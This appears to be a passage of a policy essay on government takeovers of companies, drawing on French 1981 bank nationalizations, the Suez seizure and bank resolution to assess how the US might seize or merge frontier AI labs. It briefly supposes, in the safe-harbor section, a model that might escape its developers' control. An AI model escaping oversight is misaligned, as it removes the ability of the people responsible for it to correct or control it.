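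According to officials quoted in *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981), Moussa had disavowed the takeover bids and promised the Treasury that he would stop them. His board disowned him, and he resigned on October 21. Three of the board members ran companies that were also on the nationalization list, so they had reason to stay on good terms with the government. On November 9 prosecutors charged Moussa with currency offenses and with defrauding a client.

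The charges came from a customs raid a year earlier, which had uncovered 450 secret Swiss accounts that the bank had opened for clients, and a scheme to smuggle gold coins to Canada. Brooks says the government could find nothing illegal in the Swiss sale itself. Banks usually settled such cases with a fine, and White called the prosecution "an act of vengeance". The court later acquitted Moussa, according to *Demise*, a history of the Becker firm on agbecker.us. Beijing could undo the sale of Manus because the founders were in China and Meta had business to protect there. Paris had power over Moussa but not over Pargesa's owners, so it could prosecute him but not get the Swiss bank back.

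The state eventually got the Swiss bank back. In February 1982 Paribas, which by then held 47.5 percent of the bank, agreed with Pargesa to run it jointly. In May 1984 Pargesa sold Paribas another 22.5 percent, bringing its stake to 70 percent, though Pargesa kept an equal say in management. These figures come from a 1984 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, whose majority had fought the nationalizations and would have had little reason to make them look successful.

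The foreign partners' warnings were partly true. Warburg and Paribas ended some of their cross-shareholdings in 1983. But Paribas opened four foreign branches and six offices in its first years under state ownership, and by 1984 it owned all of Becker, whose head had said in 1981 that he would want to end the relationship as quickly as possible. Foreign partners had made their threats while the bill could still be changed, so the threats were a poor guide to what they would do.

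Suez, the other holding company, lost far more. Its consolidated balance sheet shrank from 327.9 billion francs in 1981 to 197.2 billion in 1982, while that of Paribas grew from 288.0 billion to 346.8 billion. Resistance may have earned Paribas gentler treatment, since the Sénat's report treats the choice of its new chairman, a senior civil servant, as a gesture meant to calm staff and partners after the scandal. But the main reason for the difference is probably that the state wanted direct control of several deposit banks that Suez had owned.

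### What notice did to the price

Another bank, Crédit Commercial de France, had a simpler plan to get money out. Its head, Jean-Maxime Lévêque, intended to pay shareholders an early dividend for 1981 before the state took the bank's profits. The Assembly then voted to subtract any such payment from the owners' compensation. In a letter reprinted in Sénat hearings, Lévêque explained that he dropped the plan because shareholders would have paid tax on the dividend and lost the same amount of untaxed compensation.

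The bill spared banks with less than a billion francs in deposits. Lévêque also predicted that these banks would avoid growing for fear of being nationalized next, and might look for foreign buyers. Parliament had spared banks with foreign majority owners too, to avoid trouble abroad.

Compensation was harder to get right, because share prices had reflected the risk of nationalization for some time beforehand. The first version of the law tried to solve this by using older figures. Half of a listed company's value came from its average share price between 1978 and 1980, a quarter from its book value and a quarter from ten times its average profit. The government would pay in bonds redeemed over 15 years.

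Conservative senators and deputies challenged the law before France's Constitutional Council, which can block a law before it takes effect. In its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982), the Council accepted the nationalizations and the payment in bonds. But it held that owners must receive what their shares would have been worth without the threat of nationalization, and that the law's compensation formula didn't ensure this. The formula used three years of share prices without correcting for inflation, which favored declining companies over growing ones. It also left out the assets and profits of subsidiaries, so two equally valuable groups could get very different sums depending on their accounting. Shareholders also lost their dividends for 1981.

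The judges sympathized with the wish for a quick and simple method but ruled that this could not justify underpaying shareholders. Because the rest of the law depended on the compensation, the whole law had to go back to parliament. The judges also struck out a clause that let the new managers sell foreign subsidiaries at their own discretion. That clause was the law's main way to deal with countries that objected to a French state owner.

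The government replaced the formula within weeks. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade, 1982) prints the old and new versions side by side. The new formula took the highest monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, added the dividends for 1980 and raised the total by 14 percent, roughly a year's inflation at the time. That period ended before the election, so the price reflected much less fear of nationalization.

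| One share of Crédit Commercial de France | Francs |
|---|---|
| Compensation under the first law | 163.76 |
| Average market price in 1980 | 178.52 |
| Average price from January 1 to May 8, 1981 | 207.12 |
| Compensation under the new formula, estimated | about 250 |
| Value according to three accounting firms the bank hired | 325 |

The estimate applies the new formula to the average price for early 1981, because Lévêque's letter does not give the best single month. On that basis, the shareholders got about 50% more by going to court. The challenge delayed the takeover by less than two months, in a process that took nine. It also gave the nationalizations a legal basis that their opponents could no longer attack.

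### Two days in Egypt

Egypt prepared its takeover of the Suez Canal Company in secret. The company ran the canal under an Egyptian concession that had twelve years left, and most of its owners were British and French. President Gamal Abdel Nasser decided to nationalize it after the United States and Britain withdrew their offers to help pay for a dam at Aswan. On July 23, 1956, he put Mahmoud Younes, an engineer who advised him on petroleum, in charge of the takeover.

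Adel Ezzat, one of Younes's two assistants, described the operation 50 years later in Daily News Egypt's *The day Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal*. The three men had 48 hours, a few publications about the canal and no informant inside the company. They recruited about 30 others and told them only to pack some clothes. Even the drivers did not know where they were going. At about 4 p.m. on July 26, at a military base near Ismailia, the recruits learned that they would take over the company's offices in three cities. Some hesitated, fearing how the British would react.

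Nasser gave the signal to move during a speech in Alexandria that evening by saying the name of Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman who built the canal. He repeated it, seemingly to make sure the unarmed groups heard it. At around seven, they walked into mostly empty offices and told the guards that Egypt had nationalized the company. According to the book *Suez Crisis 1956*, Nasser had told his own ministers only that morning, and most of them sat in stunned silence.

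By the time Nasser told the crowd, Egypt had already published the law in its official gazette and frozen the company's assets in the country, according to the BBC's *Egypt seizes Suez Canal*. The law promised shareholders the previous day's closing price in Paris. Nobody had expected a seizure, so that price did not reflect any fear of one, and Egypt avoided the problem that French officials later needed two attempts to solve. But Egypt would pay only after it had received all the company's property, including its property abroad.

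The law also ordered the company's staff to stay at their posts. Anyone who left without permission could go to prison and lose their pension. But in mid-September, most of the foreign pilots, who guided ships through the canal, stopped work with the company's encouragement. Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits from other countries.

Secrecy did not protect Egypt from retaliation. Britain and France froze Egyptian assets within days, and the United States soon did the same. Israel, Britain and France attacked at the end of October. Egypt sank ships to block the canal, which stayed closed until the following spring. American pressure forced the invaders to withdraw, and Nasser kept the canal. Gulf News' *The day Abdul Nasser revolutionised the Arab world* (2016) calls the war a military victory for Britain but a political disaster.

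It is hard to say how much of this the secrecy caused. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, would probably have objected just as strongly to an announced takeover, and France had its own quarrel with Nasser over the war in Algeria. Advance notice might even have helped Egypt's opponents, since the last British troops had left the canal only weeks before and could have returned. But secrecy did rule out an agreement on terms before the seizure, when a settlement would have been cheaper.

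The legal case against Egypt was weaker than the country's critics expected. Nasser argued that the canal company was Egyptian and that a state may nationalize its own companies, and he repeated this in *Speech by President Nasser of the United Arab Republic, September 15, 1956*. Britain and France failed to reverse the takeover in court, according to the Wilson Center's introduction to Nasser's *Speech by President Nasser, Alexandria, July 26* (1956).

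By acting without warning, Egypt took everything the Suez Canal Company owned inside the country but almost nothing it owned abroad. In a 1958 settlement, Egypt agreed to pay 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt. It used them to become an investment company, Compagnie financière de Suez, and built a banking group over the next two decades. France nationalized the company in 1982.

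### When surprise pays

A surprise takeover stops owners from moving assets, but the government gives up most of what would make it last. It can't ask parliament for approval first, so it has less legal authority and no public consent, and it can consult few people who know the business. Afterwards, everyone it deals with will wonder whether they are next, including companies it never meant to take over.

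A small calculation shows how much the owners must be able to move for surprise to be worthwhile. Suppose the business is worth 100 to the state. With notice, the owners move a share *m* of it abroad, and the state keeps the rest. With surprise, the state gets everything, but a court reverses the takeover with probability *r*, and retaliation costs *k*. Surprise does better when

100*m* > 100*r* + *k*

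If *r* is 40 percent and *k* is 10, surprise is the better choice only if the owners could otherwise move more than half the business. Paribas lost control of less than that, and later regained some of it, so on these invented numbers France was right to go through parliament. Egypt's courts were never likely to reverse Nasser's order, so his *r* was close to zero, but his *k* included the war that followed.

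Surprise matters differently when a government takes over an AI lab because model weights can be copied. If the owners learn of the takeover and send the weights abroad, the government still gets a copy, but it no longer has the only one. Surprise makes it no easier to keep staff, customers and chips. It therefore protects only exclusive control of the weights, and a government that cares mainly about something else gains little from it.

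### Could a government surprise a frontier lab?

The Suez operation worked with three people knowing the plan because their recruits only had to enter some offices and tell the guards who was in charge. To take control of a lab's models, the government would need people who could find every copy, cancel employees' access and keep the servers running. It would also need the cloud companies' cooperation, and lawyers, budget officials and law-enforcement agencies would have to know about the plan.

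If each person who knew of a plan had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 3 percent with three people, 26 percent with 30 and 95 percent with 300. Real leaks are not independent, and a government can limit what each person knows, as Younes did. But a government forcing a merger would have to seize several labs on the same night, because the first lab it seized would warn the rest.

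The export-control order of June 2026 shows that Washington can surprise a lab on a smaller scale. Officials needed only a letter, existing rules and a company that obeyed. A seizure would require much more, because officials would have to run what they took and could not count on the staff to help.

The government could only partly secure the weights overnight. With the cloud companies' help, it could cut off outside access within hours, though this might also stop the service for customers. It could not rule out that an employee had copied the weights the month before, or that the lab had an encrypted backup in another country. Officials could order people to hand over copies and threaten them with prison, but could not check whether everyone had complied.

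The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude, would almost certainly also stop an American government from ordering researchers to work, as Egypt ordered the canal's staff to. Officials could offer higher pay and put pressure on people who depend on visas, but researchers who learned from the news that the state owned their employer might still refuse.

The largest obstacle to a surprise takeover is legal authority. Congress could authorize one, but it debates bills in public, so owners would hear about the bill well before any vote. The French law gives an idea of how much warning they could have. Without Congress, a president would have to rely on emergency powers, which do not currently seem to allow the seizure of an American company.

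In April 1952, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that he thought would hurt the war effort in Korea. The companies sued at once. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had needed authority from Congress, and the government, which had held the mills for eight weeks, gave them back.

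The steel companies got back roughly what they had lost. A lab that won the same case would get its offices and shares back, but officials would have had eight weeks to copy its weights and read its unpublished research. A court can order the government to delete the files and forbid it to use them, but it can't make people forget what they learned. This gives an unscrupulous government a reason to seize a lab even if it expects to lose in court. It also gives judges a reason to stop a seizure in the first few days, before hearing the full case.

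### Taking two shares instead of a company

The takeover that Porcaro describes, in which the government seizes only the two shares that control Anthropic, would require far less preparation. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays just compensation, and company shares count as property.

This would suit a government that wanted surprise, because only two holders would have to give anything up. A new board could be instructing the managers by the next morning, the cloud companies would still have the same customer, and nobody would have to occupy a data center. Porcaro imagines this happening after a dramatic event, such as a new war, a bioweapon made in the company's laboratory, or a model close to becoming dangerous or uncontrollable.

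It is unclear how much the government would owe. Porcaro thinks the price would be above zero, because control of the company is worth something even without a claim on its profits. A price of 1 percent of Anthropic's target valuation would be $14 billion. The other shareholders could argue that the government had in effect taken their property too. That argument would be stronger if officials closed the company than if they kept running it much as before. But Anthropic's own documents would count against it. As a public benefit corporation, the company may put its mission ahead of profit, and it warns investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

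Porcaro raises several objections besides the lawsuits that such a novel method would bring. If the president acted alone, the companies could make the argument that defeated Truman. Engineers could leave, and markets could react badly. The French case suggests another difficulty, because the Constitutional Council rejected a cheap and convenient way to price shares that left owners with too little. That ruling has no force in American law, but an American judge might object for the same reason to paying a few billion dollars for control of a trillion-dollar company.

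Anthropic also has time to respond, because Porcaro published the argument while the company was still marketing its shares. It could, for example, try to change its charter so that either share loses its votes if a government seizes it. A court might refuse to enforce that clause, but the dispute would slow the plan, which was attractive because it was fast.

Other companies have similar weak points. According to Porcaro, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of its stock but appoints the entire board, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 61 percent of Meta's votes with about 13 percent of its stock. Founders chose these structures to keep control while raising money from outsiders, but this also reduces the number of people a government would have to confront.

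### Closing a bank over a weekend

American regulators routinely prepare takeovers of failing banks in secret. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asks other banks for bids while the failing bank is still open. Regulators usually close it on a Friday evening. FDIC staff then take stock of what the bank holds and transfer the accounts, and the branches reopen by Monday, often under the buyer's name. The preparations must stay secret because depositors who learned of them would rush to withdraw their money.

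Hardly anyone calls the surprise closure of a failing bank lawless, because Congress set the rules in public and only the date is secret. Once a bank's capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it, and the owners of a nationally chartered bank can challenge the closure in court within 30 days. A 2010 law covers other financial companies whose collapse could endanger the whole system. If the company's board objects, the Treasury secretary asks a federal judge in a sealed case for permission to seize the company, and the judge has 24 hours to decide. Anyone who recklessly reveals the request faces up to five years in prison.

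The method fails when there isn't enough time to prepare. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, during business hours, before they had found a buyer. That Sunday, they had to guarantee all its deposits to prevent runs on other banks.

Congress could write a similar law for AI labs, with conditions for a takeover, a sealed hearing before a judge and a fixed rule for compensation. That would remove the worst legal weakness of a surprise takeover and let officials prepare openly for one without announcing its date. A lab would still be harder to take over than a bank. A failed bank's shareholders have usually lost nearly everything before regulators arrive, whereas a lab's owners would be losing one of the most valuable companies in the world. Regulators already have a bank's accounts, and another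 bank's staff can serve its customers by Monday, but a lab's research depends on particular people, who could decide over the weekend not to come back.

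## How a consolidation plan could reduce the incentive to act first

A government that goes through Congress before merging AI labs gives them months of warning, so its plan must make waiting or cooperating at least as attractive as racing, relocating, publishing model weights or fighting the merger. This has to be true for every lab, because a single lab that publishes its weights can undermine a plan that suits all the others.

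### What waiting has to be worth

Suppose a lab is worth 100 to its owners as an independent company. The owners expect a 40 percent chance of a takeover that would pay them 50, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Racing would cost 5 but raise the takeover payment to 70, because the lab would enter the merger in a stronger position. Racing is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 − 5 = 83, so the owners race.

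If the government fixes the payment at 70, based on the lab's position at a past date, waiting is worth 60 + 28 = 88. Racing is still worth 83, since the lab would spend the 5 without raising its payment.

A cut-off date set in the past stops the race even if the payment is low, but a low payment gives owners a reason to fight the takeover. The last column of the table assumes that a political campaign costs 4 and cuts the chance of a takeover to 30 percent.

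| Payment in a takeover | Waiting | Racing | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, or 70 for a lab that raced | 80 | 83 | 81 |
| Fixed at 50 | 80 | 75 | 81 |
| Fixed at 70 | 88 | 83 | 87 |

The campaign saves the owners a tenth of the difference between 100 and the payment, so it is worth its cost only if the payment is below 60. A government that tried to merge the labs while paying their owners little could end the race and still face a fight like Labour's with Tate & Lyle.

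Owners also have to believe the promise. Suppose a government that broke it would pay 50 to a lab that had waited and 70 to one that had raced. Racing is worth 83 either way, while waiting is worth 88 if the government keeps its word and 80 if it does not. Waiting therefore wins only if the lab puts the chance that the promise holds above 37.5 percent, because 80 + 0.375 × 8 = 83. With *C* as the cost of racing, *p* as the chance of a takeover and *G* as what racing adds to the payment when the promise fails, the trust a plan needs is

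1 − *C*/(*pG*)

If the chance of a takeover doubles to 80 percent, the required trust rises from 37.5 to about 69 percent. A promise that satisfied the labs when a merger was only being discussed might not satisfy them once a bill was close to passing.

### Cut-off dates

Tax officials know this problem well, because people who expect a tax to rise try to act before it does, which is called forestalling. In 2009 the British government announced a 50 percent top rate of income tax, more than a year before it took effect, according to the IFS, a research institute. People with high incomes moved at least £16 billion of income forward to pay 40 percent on it instead, according to *The additional rate of income tax*, an analysis by the OBR, Britain's official forecaster. This cost the government about £1 billion, and its March 2010 estimate had not allowed for any forestalling.

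A merger plan with a future cut-off date would also encourage labs to race. If a bill based each lab's payment on its position next January, the labs would race until January. To avoid this, the cut-off date has to be no later than the announcement.

Britain followed this rule when it extended value added tax to private school fees. The government announced on July 29, 2024 that it would charge 20 percent from the following January. To stop parents from avoiding the tax by paying early, it also taxed fees paid between the announcement and October 30 for terms starting in January or later, according to DLA Piper's *Private schooling in UK will become VATable* (2024). Even parents who had anticipated the tax and paid before July 29 could not be sure of avoiding it, according to *How does VAT work?*, a guide by the law firm Mitchells Roberton.

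Britain's capital gains rules can reach back much further. The tax on a sale normally depends on the date of the contract, even if the sale is completed much later. Forsters' *An update on corporate and property taxes* (2024) described taxpayers "racing to exchange contracts before Budget Day" that October. An investor could also sign a contract to sell to a family trust, complete it only after finding a real buyer, and pay the old rate. HMRC's *Capital Gains Manual* gives the example of an investor who did this in January 2023, 21 months before the Budget. Under the new rule, this investor pays the higher rate because the rate depends on when the sale is completed. A shop owner who agreed to sell to a developer in July 2024, but could not complete until June 2025 because of delays, can keep the old rate by declaring that getting it was not a purpose of the contract.

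HMRC can ask about motive because an ordinary sale looks different from a sale to a family trust. Officials would struggle to tell whether a lab started a training run to improve its place in a merger or would have started it anyway. Applying a fixed date regardless of motive is simpler, but it treats honest growth as forestalling.

Britain's nationalization of aircraft makers and shipbuilders shows how much owners can lose when compensation is based on an early valuation date. Labour won power in 1974 with a commitment to take over both industries. In March 1975 the minister, Tony Benn, announced that compensation for 43 companies would depend on their value in the six months before the election, according to Hansard (1986). For listed companies, that meant the average share price from September 1973 to February 1974, as the European Court of Human Rights (1985) records in the case of one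 shipbuilder. Nothing the owners did after the election could raise their payment. But when the state took over that shipbuilder on July 1, 1977, the prices were more than three years old, and the government did not adjust them for inflation, which had passed 20 percent since the election.

An AI lab's price goes out of date much faster. Anthropic's valuation was $800 billion in April 2026, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026), and its target valuation in October was $1.4 trillion. A takeover in October at the April price would have paid its owners 57 percent of the target. American courts normally value property on the day the government takes it, excluding changes in value caused by the government's own project, so Anthropic's owners would have had a good case for more.

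A plan could avoid much of this by using the past cut-off date to fix each lab's percentage of the merged company, and valuing the whole company on the day of the takeover. A lab would not increase its percentage by racing, and all the owners would share in the growth since the cut-off date.

### Shares, penalties and freezes

A plan can also set percentages without regard to rank, as when Vickers and English Electric took equal stakes in BAC. This removes the reason to compete to be the lead lab. A plan can have an effect without going that far. In Gan's model, halving how much a head start counts slows the race as much as halving the commercial prize does, and cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third.

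The plan controls only part of what the labs are racing for, however. If the chance of a takeover is 40 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that the labs will keep competing for customers, so they still have most of their ordinary reasons to race. Equal shares also give a stronger lab a reason to fight the merger. If two labs worth 70 and 30 each get half of the merged company, the stronger one loses 20.

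A plan could also reduce the payment to any lab that raced, moved assets abroad or published its weights. In the worked example, racing is worth 3 more than waiting. A deduction could remove that advantage without a cut-off date, but it would have to exceed 7.5 because the lab would face it only in the 40 percent of cases where a takeover happens. If officials detected only half of the labs that raced, the deduction would have to exceed 15.

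French deputies used a deduction to stop the early dividend that Crédit Commercial de France had planned. Britain's *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* had a section on companies that had returned capital to shareholders after a "safeguarding date". The Act also provided for recovering assets that companies had transferred away.

Officials can trace money and buildings through records, but they would have to define and measure a lab's speed before they could penalize it. The White House accord of September 2026 gives the labs outside auditors, who could in principle check how much computing power goes into research, but it sets no limit on that amount. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

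Rewarding labs for safety work would not replace a limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every lab must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Deductions from a lab's payment also would not deter an employee from leaking the weights, because the employee would not receive that payment anyway.

A freeze on exports and releases would directly limit labs' ability to move abroad or publish model weights. It would have to take effect the moment officials announced it, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did in June. The British act prohibited the transfer of certain works and let the state acquire other companies that had received assets from the industry after a set date, unless a minister had approved the transfers. A similar French law might have covered the shares that Paribas moved between its subsidiaries,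 but it could not have reached the Swiss company that bought them.

A freeze has similar limits for labs, since it would not recover an encrypted copy of the weights already abroad. Every lab would also learn from the freeze that a takeover was being planned, and the freeze would not stop them from racing or suing. Officials could make it less alarming by requiring approval for large transfers and leaving ordinary hiring in London alone.

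### Safe harbors and security

Safe harbor agreements promised forest owners that their duties would not grow if woodpeckers arrived. An equivalent promise to AI labs would be that testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results would not worsen their position. This would reduce their incentive to avoid testing.

A sensible government would not promise to ignore a report that a model might escape its developers' control, but it could promise to pay the lab that made the report at least what the lab was worth beforehand. The owners would then lose nothing by reporting the risk, and officials could still act on it. However, a later administration might withdraw the promise, as happened with the habitat rule in 2026.

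Better security for model weights mainly prevents leaks by employees and theft by outsiders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no AI company at the time met even the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The top two levels, meant to stop hostile states, could require windowless workrooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and private lives.

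Belfield expects these security measures to hurt recruitment and retention, so they could drive out the researchers the government wants to keep. Companies also can't lawfully refuse to hire non-citizens unless the government requires it, and no lab wants to slow its research if its rivals don't slow theirs. Officials would therefore have to impose the rules on all the labs at once. Even then, the rules would not stop a lab's own management from publishing the weights unless someone outside the company also had to approve any copying of them.

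### Joining early

A government could also offer good terms to labs that join before anyone forces them to. The weakest labs would probably accept first, because an equal share is worth most to them, and the leader would probably hold out. This happened to some extent in Britain, where Bristol was close to ruin when it joined BAC.

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions and seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance. The partnership would need the companies to join willingly and would let them profit. The US government would make the final decisions, but the other members could object or withdraw.

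The plan has five phases. The members first agree on a pilot project and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips. The pilot then builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model. If it succeeds, the members repeat this at a larger scale with each new generation of chips. In the fourth phase, the partnership absorbs the remaining private labs. Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, though nobody bans private labs from training frontier models. A lab that stays out can train smaller models or build on the partnership's. The last phase is agreements with rival states on monitoring.

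This makes cooperation somewhat more worthwhile, since members keep profits and the right to leave. But the plan sets no rules for what labs may do before its fourth phase, and Belfield expects a decision to expand only every one to two years. A lab that expected to lose access to the best chips would have years to buy as many as it could, much as British parents could have paid school fees early. The choice of partners for the pilot could also set off a contest. One of Belfield's models is the F-35 fighter program, which has a single lead contractor and many subcontractors, similar to the arrangement between Vickers and English Electric.

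The partnership could reduce hoarding by announcing on the first day that it would allocate later chips according to what each lab owned that day. Buying more afterwards would not improve a lab's allocation, though it would still give the lab more chips of its own.

Belfield also assumes that rising costs will make companies want partners, since training clusters could soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has made purchase commitments on that scale without joining any such project. Those contracts also cover computing for its customers, so the argument may still hold for later generations. But a lab with that much capacity under contract does not need to accept an early offer.

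### OpenAI's pledge to assist another project

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, with the details worked out case by case. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as a way to avoid racing in the late stages of AGI development.

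Unlike Belfield's partnership, OpenAI's pledge covers the period before a merger, and it would take one lab out of the race when the danger is greatest. But OpenAI, the company that would have to stop, decides whether the other project is safe enough and close enough. The pledge applies only when another project is ahead, so it gives OpenAI no reason to slow down while it leads. It also has no rule for several labs that are about equally close, or for what OpenAI's shareholders would receive.

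*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that OpenAI published in April 2026, does not repeat the charter's pledge, an omission Desmarais also noticed. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Working together on a problem is a much smaller commitment than giving up the race. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the pledge stands.

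A government-led merger might not have qualified under the old pledge. OpenAI also commits in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in its 2026 principles it promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". It could cite either passage as a reason to oppose a merger.

### Antitrust law

Labs that wanted to combine before a government forced them to could break American competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) finds several legal risks even in cooperation on safety, which is much less than a merger. Courts could treat a joint pause in development as an agreement to restrict output, or a division of research topics as an agreement to divide the market. Rivals who exchange technical plans might be sharing competitively sensitive information. The government's guidelines on collaboration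 between competitors, which dated from 2000, lapsed in 2024. Anthropic asked regulators that year for guidance on what is allowed.

Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because labs don't want to be investigated. Messages between OpenAI and Anthropic about merger terms could widen the FTC's existing investigation of both.

Antitrust law leaves some room for labs to cooperate. Gan notes that courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead proposes new safe harbors modeled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Most of this would help labs work together as separate companies. But a plan that relied on voluntary mergers would probably need an exemption from Congress, since a friendly administration cannot stop state attorneys general or private companies from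 suing.

### Can a government promise to pay?

Congress could write the cut-off date, the shares and the payment into law before there is a crisis. That would give owners less to fight about in court and a firmer basis for trust than a minister's speech. Debating the bill would alert the labs, so the cut-off date would have to be the day the bill was introduced or earlier. The labs would also lobby over its terms.

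The hardest problem is giving owners a reason to trust a government strong enough to take their company, and a law does not solve it. The government can break its promises after the takeover, when the owners have nothing left to bargain with, and a later Congress can repeal the law.

British aircraft makers found that a minister's assurance was worth little once the government changed. In 1960 Duncan Sandys told Parliament that the government would not buy shares in the merged aircraft groups, but in 1977 a Labour government took over one of them, the British Aircraft Corporation. The takeover broke no promise, because Sandys had spoken only for his own government. English Electric and Vickers were among the owners who challenged the compensation at the European Court of Human Rights, in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*. They lost in 1986 because the court asked only whether the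 state had exceeded a wide margin of discretion.

Shareholders in Northern Rock, a British bank that the state took over in 2008, did worse. The law behind the takeover also set the assumptions for valuing their shares, and they received nothing. According to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commissioners* (2009), the court would have intervened only if the state's judgment had been "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The judges stressed that only the government would put money into the bank, which is hardly true of a frontier lab.

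American courts have been tougher on the government when it breaks a contract. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favorable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government owed damages. Labs would therefore be wise to ask for a signed contract with a fixed sum. But the banks waited seven years for that ruling, and damages would not satisfy an employee who objects to what the government does with the model.

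The government could also deposit some of the money with an independent trustee, who would pay it to the lab after a takeover unless the lab had raced. In the worked example, a lab that doesn't trust the government at all expects 50 from a takeover if it waits. A deposit of 10 raises that to 60 even if the government breaks its promise, so waiting is worth 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, which is more than racing is worth. The smallest deposit that works is 7.5. On that scale, the deposit for a company valued at $1.4 trillion would be $105 billion, and Congress would have to approve the money for a takeover that might never happen.

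Owners could instead keep something the government needs. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties each approve it with a cryptographic key. Belfield's concern is chip smuggling, but a lab's former owners could hold one of the keys until they were paid. The government could still run the models it had seized, but could not train a successor on those chips. This would also let the owners delay urgent safety work over a price dispute, and the hardware is not ready.

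A government that expects to deal with an industry again has a reason to pay its debts, but one that merges every frontier lab has no other lab left to reassure. It would still need chip suppliers, lenders for its data centers, and researchers who can resign, and all of them would be watching how it treated the previous owners. As long as the merged company depends on them, their attention probably protects the labs more than any clause in the law. That protection would weaken as AI took over more of the research.

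The government also has reason to doubt the labs. OpenAI's 2026 principles allow the company to change how it operates if it is open about the changes. A lab that took a deposit could also copy its weights abroad the next day. Both sides would be safer if the government paid in stages, each after an audit of the lab's chips, staff and stored copies, though no audit can prove that no hidden copy exists.
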